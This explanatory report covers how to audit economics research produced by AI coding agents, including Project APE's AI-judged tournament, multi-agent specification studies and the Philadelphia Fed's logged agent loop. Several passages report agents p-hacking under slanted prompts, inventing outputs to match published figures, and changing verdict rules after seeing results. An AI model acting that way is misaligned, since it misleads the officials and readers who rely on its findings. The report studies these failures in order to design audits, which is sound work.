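The lab publishes the papers with their data and R code. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, it also publishes each research plan with a time stamp meant to show that the plan came before the analysis. The public repository leaves out the agent's own code and the tournament system, so an outsider can rerun a paper's regressions but not the process that chose its question or the tournament that ranked it.

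A plan's time stamp shows when the agent saved it, but the agent could have explored the data before writing the plan. An auditor needs the run log to rule that out.

### How the tournament works

The lab ranks the papers by comparing them in pairs. One reason to prefer this to scoring each paper out of 100 is that language models tend to use only a few values on a scale. When the economist Scott Cunningham asked a small OpenAI model to rate political speeches from −100 to +100, all 285,376 scores were multiples of 25, which allows only nine values. With so few values, hundreds of APE papers would tie.

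A match has four steps:

1. The system picks two papers. Both may come from agents, or one may be among 43 human-written benchmarks, of which nine appeared in the American Economic Review and 34 in the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy.
2. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares them without being told who wrote which.
3. The judge also sees the pair in the opposite order, because language models can favour a paper for its position.
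4. The system updates both papers' ratings.

Claude writes the papers, so the lab chose a Google model as the judge. AI judges may give higher scores to text from their own model family. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) lists the five criteria: identification strategy (how the study separates cause from coincidence), novelty, policy relevance, execution quality and scope. The judge is instructed to reward credible designs even when the study finds no effect, and to penalize failed placebo tests, in which a study finds an apparent effect where there can't be one.

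Hiding the authors' names may not make the comparison blind. Zampa points out that the judge may have been trained on the human papers, because working-paper versions often circulate online before publication.

### One rating update with numbers

The ratings use TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. Each paper has an estimated quality µ and an uncertainty σ, and the ranking uses µ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that keeps a paper from reaching the top on one lucky win. Ignoring draws, the update for a winner w and a loser l is

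c² = 2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²

t = (µ_w − µ_l) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

new µ_w = µ_w + v × σ_w² / c

new µ_l = µ_l − v × σ_l² / c

Here β is the normal variation in performance from match to match, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the winner's chance of winning before the match. The factor v measures surprise and is largest when the underdog wins. Each paper's uncertainty also shrinks:

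new σ² = σ² × (1 − v × (v + t) × σ² / c²)

Suppose a new agent-written paper is matched against an established human-written one with µ = 32 and σ = 1.4. The new paper has TrueSkill's usual starting values of µ = 25 and σ = 8.33, which give it a ranking score of zero. With the usual β of 4.17, c is 10.3 and the new paper has a 25% chance of winning. If it wins, t = −0.68 and v = 1.27, so its µ rises by 1.27 × 69.4 / 10.3, or about 8.6.

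| Paper | µ | σ | Ranking score (µ − 3σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paper, before the match | 25.00 | 8.33 | 0.0 |
| New paper, if it wins | 33.59 | 5.91 | 15.9 |
| New paper, if it loses | 22.16 | 6.95 | 1.3 |
| Human paper, before the match | 32.00 | 1.40 | 27.8 |
| Human paper, if it loses | 31.76 | 1.39 | 27.6 |

After one win, the new paper has a higher estimated quality (µ) than the human paper but still ranks far below it, because its estimate is much more uncertain (σ). The new paper's ranking score would rise even after a loss, since the drop in σ outweighs the drop in µ. A low score can therefore mean either a bad paper or one with few matches, and looking at µ and σ separately helps tell which.

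### The results against human papers

Li reports that, as of April 2026, human papers had won 82.9% of their matches against agent-written ones. Zampa gives the average ranking scores as 27.8 for human papers and 12.3 for agents' papers. On Elo, the rating system used in chess, the averages were 1743 and 1263. An Elo gap of 480 points would normally mean that the human paper wins 94% of the time. The actual rate is lower, probably because agents' papers vary a lot and the best of them win far more often than an average one.

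The agents seem to have improved quickly. Cunningham, in *Claude Code 27*, put their win rate in early March at 4.7% to 7.6%, compared with about 17% in Li's data. But the lab was using a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, in February, so the change of judge may explain some of the increase.

A respectable paper could also lose to these benchmarks, since most published economics would probably lose to recent papers from the American Economic Review. Cunningham argues that a better test is whether an agent's paper would get past the editors of a good specialist journal. Zampa similarly suggests comparing agents' papers with ordinary human submissions, including rejected ones.

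Li tried to work out why the agents lose by scoring each paper's idea and execution separately. For the idea, a model summarized the introduction and abstract in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. For execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the full paper from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Human papers | Agents' papers | Gap in standard deviations |
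|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of an exceptional idea | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution score out of 5 | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |

Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the gap in quality. That figure is the gap in ideas (2.23) divided by the sum of the gaps in ideas and execution (2.23 + 0.90), so it depends on how precisely each is measured. If Gemini's execution scores contain more random error than the idea scores, the gap in execution will look smaller than it is. The models that scored the ideas also learned to judge them from where papers were published, and all the human papers came from leading journals, so the idea scores may favor those papers. Ideas may well be the agents' main weakness, but 71% isn't a precise measure of their share of the gap.

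The breakdown of execution into its components is more useful to an auditor. Li found no significant difference in robustness checks, the extra regressions that test whether a result holds under other analytical choices. Agents can produce these with little effort, so a long appendix of them is weak evidence that anyone thought carefully about the design. The largest gap was in explaining why an effect occurs, which a ministry needs to know to judge whether a policy that worked in one place would work in another.

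### Why winning doesn't make a causal claim true

About 74% of the agents' papers use a method called difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human ones. Suppose one region introduces free school breakfasts, and absence there falls from 10 days a year to 7. In a neighbouring region without the breakfasts, it falls from 9 days to 8. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

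(7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2 days

This estimate is right only if absence in the first region would also have fallen by one day without the breakfasts. If that region hired attendance officers in the same year, the estimate combines the effects of both policies. An agent without information about the officers will still write a confident paper, and a judge that reads only the paper can't detect the problem. An auditor would look up what else the region changed that year.

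Three of the tournament's five criteria are novelty, policy relevance and scope, so it also rewards qualities that have nothing to do with whether a paper's findings are true. A careful study that confirms a known result for one small programme could lose to a bold paper with a hidden coding error, even though an agency deciding whether to renew the programme needs the careful study.

More matches don't solve this. σ shrinks as a paper plays more matches, but it measures uncertainty about how the judge will rank the paper. If the judge consistently overlooks a certain mistake, σ will become very small even though the ranking is wrong. Comparing papers in pairs also produces a winner even when both papers are wrong.

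| What the tournament can establish | What an audit has to establish |
|---|---|
| The judge prefers this paper to most others | The data are real and the code produces the reported numbers |
| The design looks credible as described | The code carries out that design |
| The paper discusses its limitations | No other event explains the effect |
| The question seems important | The estimate applies to the decision at hand |

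### What the checks and readers have found

The lab also runs checks outside the tournament. Software scans each paper's code for fabricated data, and the lab tests whether the analysis replicates. A paper that fails receives "virtual losses", which lower its rating as if it had lost matches.

Adding losses to a paper's record is an odd penalty for fabrication. In the worked example, one defeat lowered an established paper's rating by only 0.2 points, so the effect depends on how many losses the lab adds. A highly rated paper with invented data might still outrank an honest but dull one. Combining integrity and quality in a single number also hides the reason for a low score. It would be better to remove the paper from the ranking and publish the failed check next to it.

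There doesn't seem to be a public count of the papers that have failed these checks or been withdrawn by the lab. Zampa writes that the lab releases intermediate versions and failures along with the finished papers, so an outsider could compile a count. Until someone does, nobody can say how common fabricated data are in the archive, and the lab's statement that the pipeline never fabricates data describes a design goal.

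Human readers have mostly given general impressions. Cunningham (2026), in *Claude Code 45*, finds APE's papers cautious in tone and honest about their results, with code nearly ready to submit to a journal. He would rate their overall production process somewhat above the typical human researcher's. *HLER* (2026), which proposes a system that keeps people involved, is more critical and links APE's full automation to "hallucinated hypotheses" and too few checks on whether a study is feasible. These views are compatible, since a well-written paper with tidy code can start from a bad question.

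Cunningham's work with Claude Code included an error that someone judging a paper by impression would miss. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to his newsletter, describes code that was supposed to compute differences-in-differences but compared groups at only one point in time. In the breakfast example, it would have compared 7 days with 8 and ignored where each region started. Claude confidently attributed the problem to other causes, including a software plugin. Cunningham caught the mistake because he knew two estimation methods should have given the same answer, and they hadn't. This wasn't an APE paper, but a reader of the finished text would have seen the right method named and had no reason to doubt it.

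### A false sign of selective reporting

Cunningham also studied the APE papers themselves, using Claude Code to collect all 651 then available and OpenAI's GPT-4o to record each paper's design, methods, figures and tables. His main question, quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, was what AI agents think the rhetoric of policy evaluation is supposed to be. The agents had picked up the field's conventions, including its preferred types of chart, without being told to.

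Cunningham then looked for p-hacking, the practice of trying different specifications until a result is statistically significant. The usual test uses the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Results with a t-statistic above about 1.96 count as significant at the 5% level. If researchers select results for significance, too many t-statistics will fall just above that threshold and too few just below. Cunningham found a spike at 2, with a bunching ratio of 1.52. A ratio near 1 would mean no excess. He published this as evidence of p-hacking on 27 March 2026.

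Three days later Cunningham retracted it, after a reader's question led him to see that he was dividing numbers that the papers had already rounded. For example, an estimate of 0.0234 with a standard error of 0.0131 has a t-statistic of 1.79, which isn't significant. A table with two decimal places shows 0.02 and 0.01, and dividing those gives exactly 2. Any t-statistic from about 1 to 5 can turn into a 2 this way. When he left out the values that were exactly 2, the ratio fell to 1.02.

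Economists had run into the same problem with human papers. *Methods Matter*, a comment in the American Economic Review, re-examined a well-known study that had found signs of p-hacking. When the comment adjusted for rounding, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences, the method that agents use most.

The corrected result is reassuring only about selection for statistical significance. An agent could also choose specifications for the direction of the effect, or drop an outcome that didn't fit, without producing a spike in t-statistics at 2. In a separate experiment, Cunningham found that agents primed to expect a negative effect changed their methods. Somebody could also improve the test by rerunning the papers with APE's published data and code and computing every t-statistic from unrounded numbers.

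### Familiar topics get better ratings

Zampa asked whether agents do better when they follow well-trodden literature. He compared the abstract of each APE paper with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A language model turned each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects ended up close together. The "literature support" of paper i is then

S_i = (1/k) × Σ exp((s_ij − 1) / τ)

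The sum runs over the k = 100 most similar abstracts, s_ij is the similarity between papers i and j, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. With τ = 0.1, an identical abstract counts as 1, one with similarity 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with similarity 0.8 counts as 0.14, so a paper on a crowded topic gets a high score.

Among 928 agent-written papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). This is a modest advantage, equivalent to a 56% chance of winning a match instead of 50%. Among the 41 human papers, the same increase was associated with 11 more points (interval −34 to 56).

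This may be because agents write better papers on topics that were common in their training data, or because the AI judge prefers what is familiar. Zampa leans towards the first explanation because a judge with that preference should have favoured familiar human papers too. But the interval for human papers includes 45, so the judge could be treating both groups alike. When Zampa tested the difference between the groups directly, it was significant for the TrueSkill ranking score but not for Elo. He calls the evidence suggestive and recommends having people judge some of the papers.

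Either explanation is a problem for a project meant to study policies that nobody has evaluated. Little research is likely to exist on those policies, so either the agents will do their weakest work on them or the judge will underrate good work.

### More papers than anyone can review

The archive grew from 651 papers to 1,000 in the two and a half weeks before 13 April, or about 20 a day. If an expert needs a day to check one paper's data, code and reasoning, keeping up would take about 20 full-time experts. The AI tournament was also stretched, with about 50 matches a day between two papers each. At that rate, new papers could play at most five matches each on average, and only if no older papers played.

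Cunningham has worked out what would happen if journals faced a similar increase in submissions. In any queue, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. A journal that receives 1,000 papers a year and takes six months over each has 500 under review. With five times as many submissions and the same turnaround, it would have 2,500 under review but no more referees. Editors normally save time by rejecting weak papers at a glance, which becomes harder when agents make every paper look competent. The fivefold increase is an assumption, and Cunningham calls part of the analysis "fan fiction".

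His proposals include requiring authors to submit code that runs, charging higher fees and using language models for the first screening. The code requirement seems the most useful, because software can then check whether the numbers can be reproduced before a person spends time on the paper. Screening by language models takes even less effort but has the same problem as APE's judge. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the paper. Using eleven reviewers instead of one doesn't help if they all miss the same flaw. Testing AI reviewers directly would show how often this happens.

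Still, the case for the project is strong. Many policies would not be evaluated at all without agents, and APE gives outsiders far more material to work with than Deloitte or HHS did. An agency needs to audit only the papers it wants to use, not all 1,000, and it can start by rerunning the code.

An agency could mislead people by choosing which evaluations to cite. If agents evaluated 1,000 policies that had no effect, and tested each at the 5% level, about 50 evaluations would find a significant effect by chance. An official looking for support could cite any of them. APE publishes every evaluation, which helps because an auditor can count the ones that found no significant effect. An agency that ran its own agents in private could show only the evaluation it liked.

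For now, the lab explicitly says the papers should not be used for evidence-based policy making, according to a May 2026 catalogue entry, *Project APE*. An official who cites a paper anyway can't hold the Zurich lab responsible, and would have to be ready to defend the estimate as the agency's own.

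## Many agents, one dataset: how analytic choices change the answer

An evaluation can use real data and correct code and still mislead the ministry that reads it. The result also depends on the specification (the set of analytic choices). Most policy questions allow hundreds of reasonable specifications, but the report usually shows only a few.

Suppose a ministry pilots free school breakfasts in one region, and absence in the pilot schools falls by two days per pupil per year (the numbers are again invented). An agent estimates the effect by difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in absence at schools without the breakfasts.

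| Specification | Change in pilot schools | Change in comparison schools | Estimated effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pilot schools, compared with the neighbouring region | −2 days | −1 day | −1 day | Extend breakfasts to every school |
| All pilot schools, compared with equally poor schools elsewhere | −2 days | −2 days | None | End the scheme |
| Poorest quarter of pilot schools, compared with equally poor schools elsewhere | −5 days | −2 days | −3 days | Fund breakfasts only in the poorest schools |

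All three choices are defensible. The neighbouring region probably had the same flu season, equally poor schools have more similar pupils, and children at the poorest schools are the most likely to stay home because of hunger. A report with only the last row would contain no false statements, but the minister wouldn't learn that absence in the other pilot schools fell by a day less than in comparable schools.

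Showing only the specification with the preferred result is selective reporting, even when researchers mean well. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses a study with a headline p-value of .051, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The analysis behind that figure used only the first four months of data and excluded one category of force, "Level 3". Data Colada accepts that these exclusions were defensible, but so were hundreds of other choices, which is how well-meaning researchers end up with a specification that favours the result they want.

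An analyst who runs only one specification can still mislead readers, who cannot tell whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the result. Until recently, checking this meant recruiting dozens of research teams, but AI agents have made it much cheaper.

### 150 agents and the same market data

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code the same task and didn't push them towards any answer. The dataset had over 7 billion rows and covered ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the US S&P 500 share index. Each agent had to estimate the yearly percentage change in six features of the market between 2015 and 2024. A hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6, which Project APE also uses. Every agent worked in a sealed container, because a trial run had shown that agents could otherwise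 read each other's reports.

Gao and Xiao measure disagreement by the interquartile range. To calculate it, line up the 150 estimates from lowest to highest, discard the bottom and top quarters, and take the distance between the two ends of what remains:

IQR = Q75 − Q25

The standard error that each agent reports covers only chance variation in the data, not the spread between analysts. In the original experiment, which used 164 human teams and other market data, this spread, termed a "nonstandard error", was about as large as the ordinary standard error.

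| Feature of the market | Middle half of the first estimates (% per year) | IQR at first | IQR after AI reviews | IQR after seeing top papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable prices are) | −0.74 to 1.70 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.63 to −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread (the part of the gap that dealers keep) | 2.33 to 7.61 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
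| Trading volume | −4.60 to 6.09 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.00 to 3.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −13.23 to −2.89 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The agents agreed closely about the quoted spread, which the instructions defined, but disagreed about "daily trading volume", which was left undefined. Ninety agents counted the dollars traded and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted the shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because SPY's price rose so much that fewer shares were worth more dollars. Within each group the agents agreed almost exactly, and the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates.

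An auditor needs to see every estimate, because a summary figure can hide such a split. The average of the two groups is growth of about 1.8%, which neither group found. The interquartile range showed the disagreement only because the smaller group's estimates extended beyond the bottom quarter, which the range leaves out. If only 30 of the 150 agents had counted shares, all their estimates would have fallen in that quarter, and the range would have been close to zero even though a fifth of the agents had found the opposite trend.

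The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents tested whether one price movement helps predict the next. All fifty Opus agents instead compared the size of price swings over shorter and longer periods. An agency that ran Opus fifty times would have seen every agent choose the same method and might have concluded that it had no real alternative.

### What reviews and good examples changed

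Two AI reviewers then scored and criticized each report. When the agents revised their work, 44% of them moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. The spread of estimates stayed about the same because, on the questions with the most room for interpretation, roughly as many agents moved away from the middle as towards it. Comments from Project APE's simulated referees may likewise improve a paper, but they don't show whether another run would have reached the opposite conclusion.

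Next, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. This had a much larger effect. For price impact, 99% of the agents ended up with the same type of measure, up from 56%, and the spread fell by 80%.

This agreement came from copying. Some of the top reports on volatility made separate adjustments for the unusual years 2020 and 2022, which only 1% of the agents had done at first. Afterwards 96% did, and the typical estimate fell from about 3% a year to either 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on the form of the regression. The top reports on trading volume disagreed about whether to count dollars or shares. Afterwards, 78 of the 90 agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao describe this as "imitation without understanding".

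The first round of runs is the most informative for an audit because those agents worked independently. Once agents have read the same examples, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Gao and Xiao studied only one heavily researched fund, so the spread of results could be quite different for welfare or education data.

### What happens when the prompt asks for a result

An official who commissions an evaluation often hopes for a particular answer. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would supply it, using data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. Two models each analyzed each paper's data ten times under each of eight prompts, for a total of 640 runs.

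When a prompt openly demanded a significant result, the agents objected or gave estimates close to the published ones. The prompt that inflated their results asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates and presented this as responsible reporting of uncertainty. Both models then searched through many specifications and picked the one with the largest effect, which in some cases tripled the estimate. The inflation was worse in studies whose design left more choices open, so a randomized trial offered more protection than an observational study.

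Asking for an upper bound is legitimate if the report also gives the lower bound. An auditor who finds "up to three days" in a report should ask for the lower bound.

More recent agents can inflate results without such a carefully worded prompt. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data in which every true effect was zero. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. With a single test chosen in advance, the figure would be 5%. If an agent runs k independent tests and reports the best, the chance of at least one false positive is

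1 − 0.95^k

By this formula, the best of about 15 tests would be expected to give 54%, and the best of about 41 would be expected to give 88%. Specifications that use the same data overlap, so the agents may have needed more attempts than these figures.

The agents also applied corrections for multiple testing, so they had the relevant statistical knowledge. In another application, on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose an analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. *Inference after coding agents* proposes estimating this tendency for each agent and adjusting the reported p-value accordingly. The method makes no assumptions about how a particular model behaves, which is useful because findings about specific models go out of date quickly.

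Pressure to match a published result can also lead agents to fabricate outputs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the original data and code give an effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08), but the published paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). An agent told to try "alternative defensible approaches" and choose the closest match could change the sample or the control variables until it reached 0.18, then describe the search as a robustness check. In the tests themselves, Claude Code and Codex had correctly determined that one analysis could not be completed, but under prompts of this kind both abandoned that assessment and filled the gaps with invented outputs, using numbers from the paper.

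### Choosing a method and stating a verdict

In an earlier experiment, 73 human teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times. Most comparisons used a random sample of 20 human teams. The agents used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer the latest models.

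Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish between choosing a method and stating a verdict. The method includes the choice of countries, the measure of immigration and the type of regression. The verdict is the conclusion drawn from the resulting estimates, here "support" or "lack of support" for the hypothesis. A rule can determine the verdict from the estimates, such as "support if at least four of the six estimates are negative and significant". Variety in methods is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on them. But if the rule also varies, an agent can look at the estimates and then choose a rule that gives the desired verdict.

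With a neutral prompt, the agents did well on both. Claude Code tried 53 specifications per run on average, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. Most estimates in all three groups showed no significant effect. Claude Code concluded "support" in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, a similar rate to the human teams (8 of 72).

Alizadeh and colleagues then slanted the prompt in two ways. The milder version told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate only moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Human researchers seem to be influenced more by their own beliefs. The teams most opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

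The stronger slanted prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, although the general instructions also said not to tune results. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. Codex barely changed, with 5 supportive verdicts. The evidence that slanted prompts mainly affect the verdict therefore comes from one agent and one prompt.

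Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump to the absence of decision rules. Claude Code wrote an explicit rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 under the stronger one. But three fewer rules can't account for 16 more supportive verdicts. Only 12 plans under the stronger prompt lacked a rule, so at least six of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs that had one.

The conclusions offer a better explanation. Ten of them quoted a rule from the plan under the neutral prompt, but only two did under the stronger prompt. In one run, the agent introduced a new rule after seeing the results: it counted the estimates that pointed in the expected direction, found 16 of 18, and declared support whether or not they were significant. A rule written in advance gives little protection unless somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

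These experiments found distortion in different places, probably because the agents were asked to produce different outputs. Asher and colleagues asked for an estimate at the upper end, and *Inference after coding agents* asked for a single finding, so the selection appeared in the number. Alizadeh and colleagues required a full table of estimates and a short verdict, and the selection appeared in the verdict. A government evaluation normally has both a headline figure and a written conclusion, and either could be slanted.

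### A multi-run audit

Gao and Xiao recommend running an analysis many times instead of trusting one estimate. Combined with the slanted prompts from the other experiments, this gives an audit that an agency could apply to the breakfast evaluation:

1. Before any runs, write down the question, the outcome that matters for the decision, and the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.
2. Give the data and the question to agents from at least two companies. Keep the runs separate and withhold the original report, so that no agent can copy an answer.
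3. Divide the runs between a neutral prompt, one that asks for evidence that breakfasts work, and one that asks for evidence that they don't.
4. Collect every estimate, including those that the agents left out of their summaries. Convert them to the same unit and plot them from lowest to highest, with the published estimate marked.
5. Apply the rule from step 1 to the estimates and compare the result with the wording of the published report.

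The neutral runs show where the published estimate stands among the alternatives. Suppose they produce 200 estimates, and only eight are at least as large as the published reduction of three days. This doesn't prove that anyone picked the published estimate for its size, since its specification may be the best one. But its authors should be able to explain why that specification is better than the 192 that gave smaller reductions. If most of the estimates are also compatible with no effect, a report that says "breakfasts reduce absence" is too confident, even if its own regression is correct.

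The two prompts slanted in opposite directions test whether an analyst sticks to the right answer under pressure, which *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes from the ability to find it. If the prompts produce different estimates, the design leaves a motivated user enough freedom to get the desired number. If the estimates stay the same and only the verdicts differ, readers should rely on the table and disregard the summary. The auditor should keep these runs out of the main plot, because they measure how far a prompt can push the answer. The runs also can't show which prompt the original analysis used, so the auditor would need the run log to find out.

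Each run should count equally in the plot. Claude Code produced 1,058 of the 1,417 estimates that Alizadeh and colleagues collected from the two agents under the neutral prompt, so pooling the estimates would have given Claude Code about three quarters of the weight.

The number of runs depends on how rare a choice the auditor wants to find. If an agent makes a certain choice in a share q of its runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is

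(1 − q)^n

A choice that an agent makes in a fifth of its runs has an 11% chance of not appearing in ten runs, but only about a 1% chance of not appearing in twenty. Twenty runs per prompt are also enough to detect a change as large as Claude Code's, from 2 supportive verdicts to 18, but not a change from 2 to 5.

The computing cost is modest: Gao and Xiao spent $634 on their 150 first-round runs, or about $85 for every twenty. Reading the results will take longer, because agents report in different units and somebody has to check the conversions. In the SPY data, almost all of the small disagreement about the quoted spread came from the form of the regression, not from real disagreement about the trend.

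The plot doesn't show which estimate is right. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, warns that it is unclear what to conclude from an analysis with many specifications, and that nuance can get lost. Counting the estimates as votes would be a mistake. If fifteen of twenty agents compare the pilot schools with the neighbouring region, they may do so only because textbooks often use neighbouring regions. An auditor should exclude specifications with clear flaws, preferably before seeing their results, and find out which remaining choice makes the estimates differ.

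Sometimes that choice belongs to the ministry. No statistical test can determine whether "trading volume" should mean dollars or shares, or whether breakfasts are meant to help all pupils or only the poorest. In such cases, the report should give both answers and identify the question each one addresses.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

Running more agents reveals only the choices on which they differ. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the original experiment had used changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend lines, but an auditor who saw only the agents' estimates would not have known that another method was common.

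To calculate the realized spread and some measures of price impact, the agents had to infer whether a buyer or a seller had started each trade. The usual method works poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY, but none of the agents checked its accuracy, so their estimates could all be wrong for the same reason.

Using agents from different companies helps only partly. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the specifications on 174 choices and found that Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Claude Code included Eastern European countries in 10% of its runs and Codex in 5%, while 25% of the human teams included them. If immigration affects public opinion differently there, most runs of both agents would have missed it.

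In the breakfast example, suppose the pilot schools began recording late pupils as present in the same year the breakfasts started. Absence would seem to fall in every specification. Twenty agents might agree on the size of the fall to within a tenth of a day, and running another hundred would make the result look more secure without correcting the error.

To catch such an error, somebody has to ask the schools how they record attendance, or compare the records with another source, such as a headcount. A human analyst who works without seeing the agents' results may choose a method that none of them considered. To check for errors in method, an auditor can plant a known effect in simulated data and see whether the agents recover it. Testing results on data held back from the search, as the Philadelphia Fed did with its agent's results, can expose a finding that fits only one sample. But held-back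 records from the same schools will contain the same recording error.

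## The Philadelphia Fed's logged agent search: re-running and testing an analysis

When an agent tries hundreds of specifications and reports the best one, readers need to know what else it tried and whether the reported specification works on new data. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, designed a procedure that lets them check both. The procedure, described in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin 2026), adapts autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Shin tries it on a forecasting problem.

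### What the agent may change

The procedure uses four files:

| File | Contents | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 attempts | The researcher |
| Evaluator | The data and the scoring rule | The researcher |
| Script | The forecasting method | The agent |
| Log | One row for each attempt | The agent, by adding rows |

The agent then repeats five steps until it has used up its budget:

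1. It reads the log and edits the script to try a new idea.
2. It saves the new version with git, a program that tracks changes to files.
3. It runs the evaluator, which gives the script only data from before each forecast date and returns a score.
4. It adds a row to the log with the score, a one-line description, and the label "keep", "discard" or "crash".
5. If the score is the best so far, the new script becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous best.

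The log entry comes before the decision in step 5, so an interruption can't erase the record of a failed attempt. A script that runs for more than 30 minutes counts as a crash.

Shin's setup relied on the agent to copy each score into the log correctly, and nothing stopped it from editing the other files. The saved versions would expose a false entry or a forbidden edit, but the public archive contains only the logs and the final code, so outsiders can read what each discarded attempt was about but can't run it again. It would be safer to have the evaluator write the log and to lock the files that the agent shouldn't edit.

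### Combining 23 forecasts

The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters to predict economic growth in the euro area. Shin's agent had to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into one. The simple average of such predictions is known to be hard to beat, because estimating a weight for each forecaster introduces errors.

In 2019, Shin and Francis Diebold proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. The method has two settings, which they chose with hindsight. The agent's task was to find a rule for choosing them using only past data.

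The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better:

RMSE = √[(1/T) × Σ (forecast − actual growth)²]

The sum runs over T = 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016. The simple average scores 1.504, so its forecasts typically missed by about 1.5 percentage points. peLASSO scores 1.400 with hindsight.

Shin ran three separate searches, all with Claude Code on Opus 4.6 and starting from the simple average. They made 232, 228 and 201 attempts. Of these 661 attempts, the agent kept 149 and discarded 504, and eight crashed. The final scores were 1.291, 0.767 and 1.216, all better than peLASSO with hindsight.

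### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

Suppose an agent tries five forecasting methods that all have a true error of 1.50. By chance, their errors on the available data are 1.53, 1.47, 1.55, 1.41 and 1.54. The agent reports the fourth as a 6% improvement, but its expected error on new data is still 1.50.

The more methods the agent tries, the larger this illusion becomes. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best of K independent attempts is

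expected best = true error − σ × m

where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.05:

| Attempts | m | Expected best score | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | None |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.37 | 8% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.36 | 9% |

Two hundred equally good methods would therefore yield an apparent improvement of 9% even if the agent had learned nothing. Shin's agent built each attempt on earlier ones, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the bias is in the same direction.

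### What happened on the held-back data

Held-back data remove this bias because the agent can't choose a method for happening to do well on data it has never seen. Shin assembled the figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended. The rule is to score the chosen method on them once, because adjusting the method after seeing the result and then testing it again would make the held-back data part of the search.

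| Method | Error relative to the simple average, 2000–2016 | Held-back data, 2017–2025 | Held-back data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 6% lower | 14% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 paper) | 5% lower | 3% lower | 7% lower |

Runs 1 and 2 kept about two fifths of their gains, while Run 3 did worse than the simple average. The pandemic probably explains part of the decline. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error on the held-back data, so the full test mostly measures how each method performed in that year. Without 2020, Run 1 kept nearly all of its gain.

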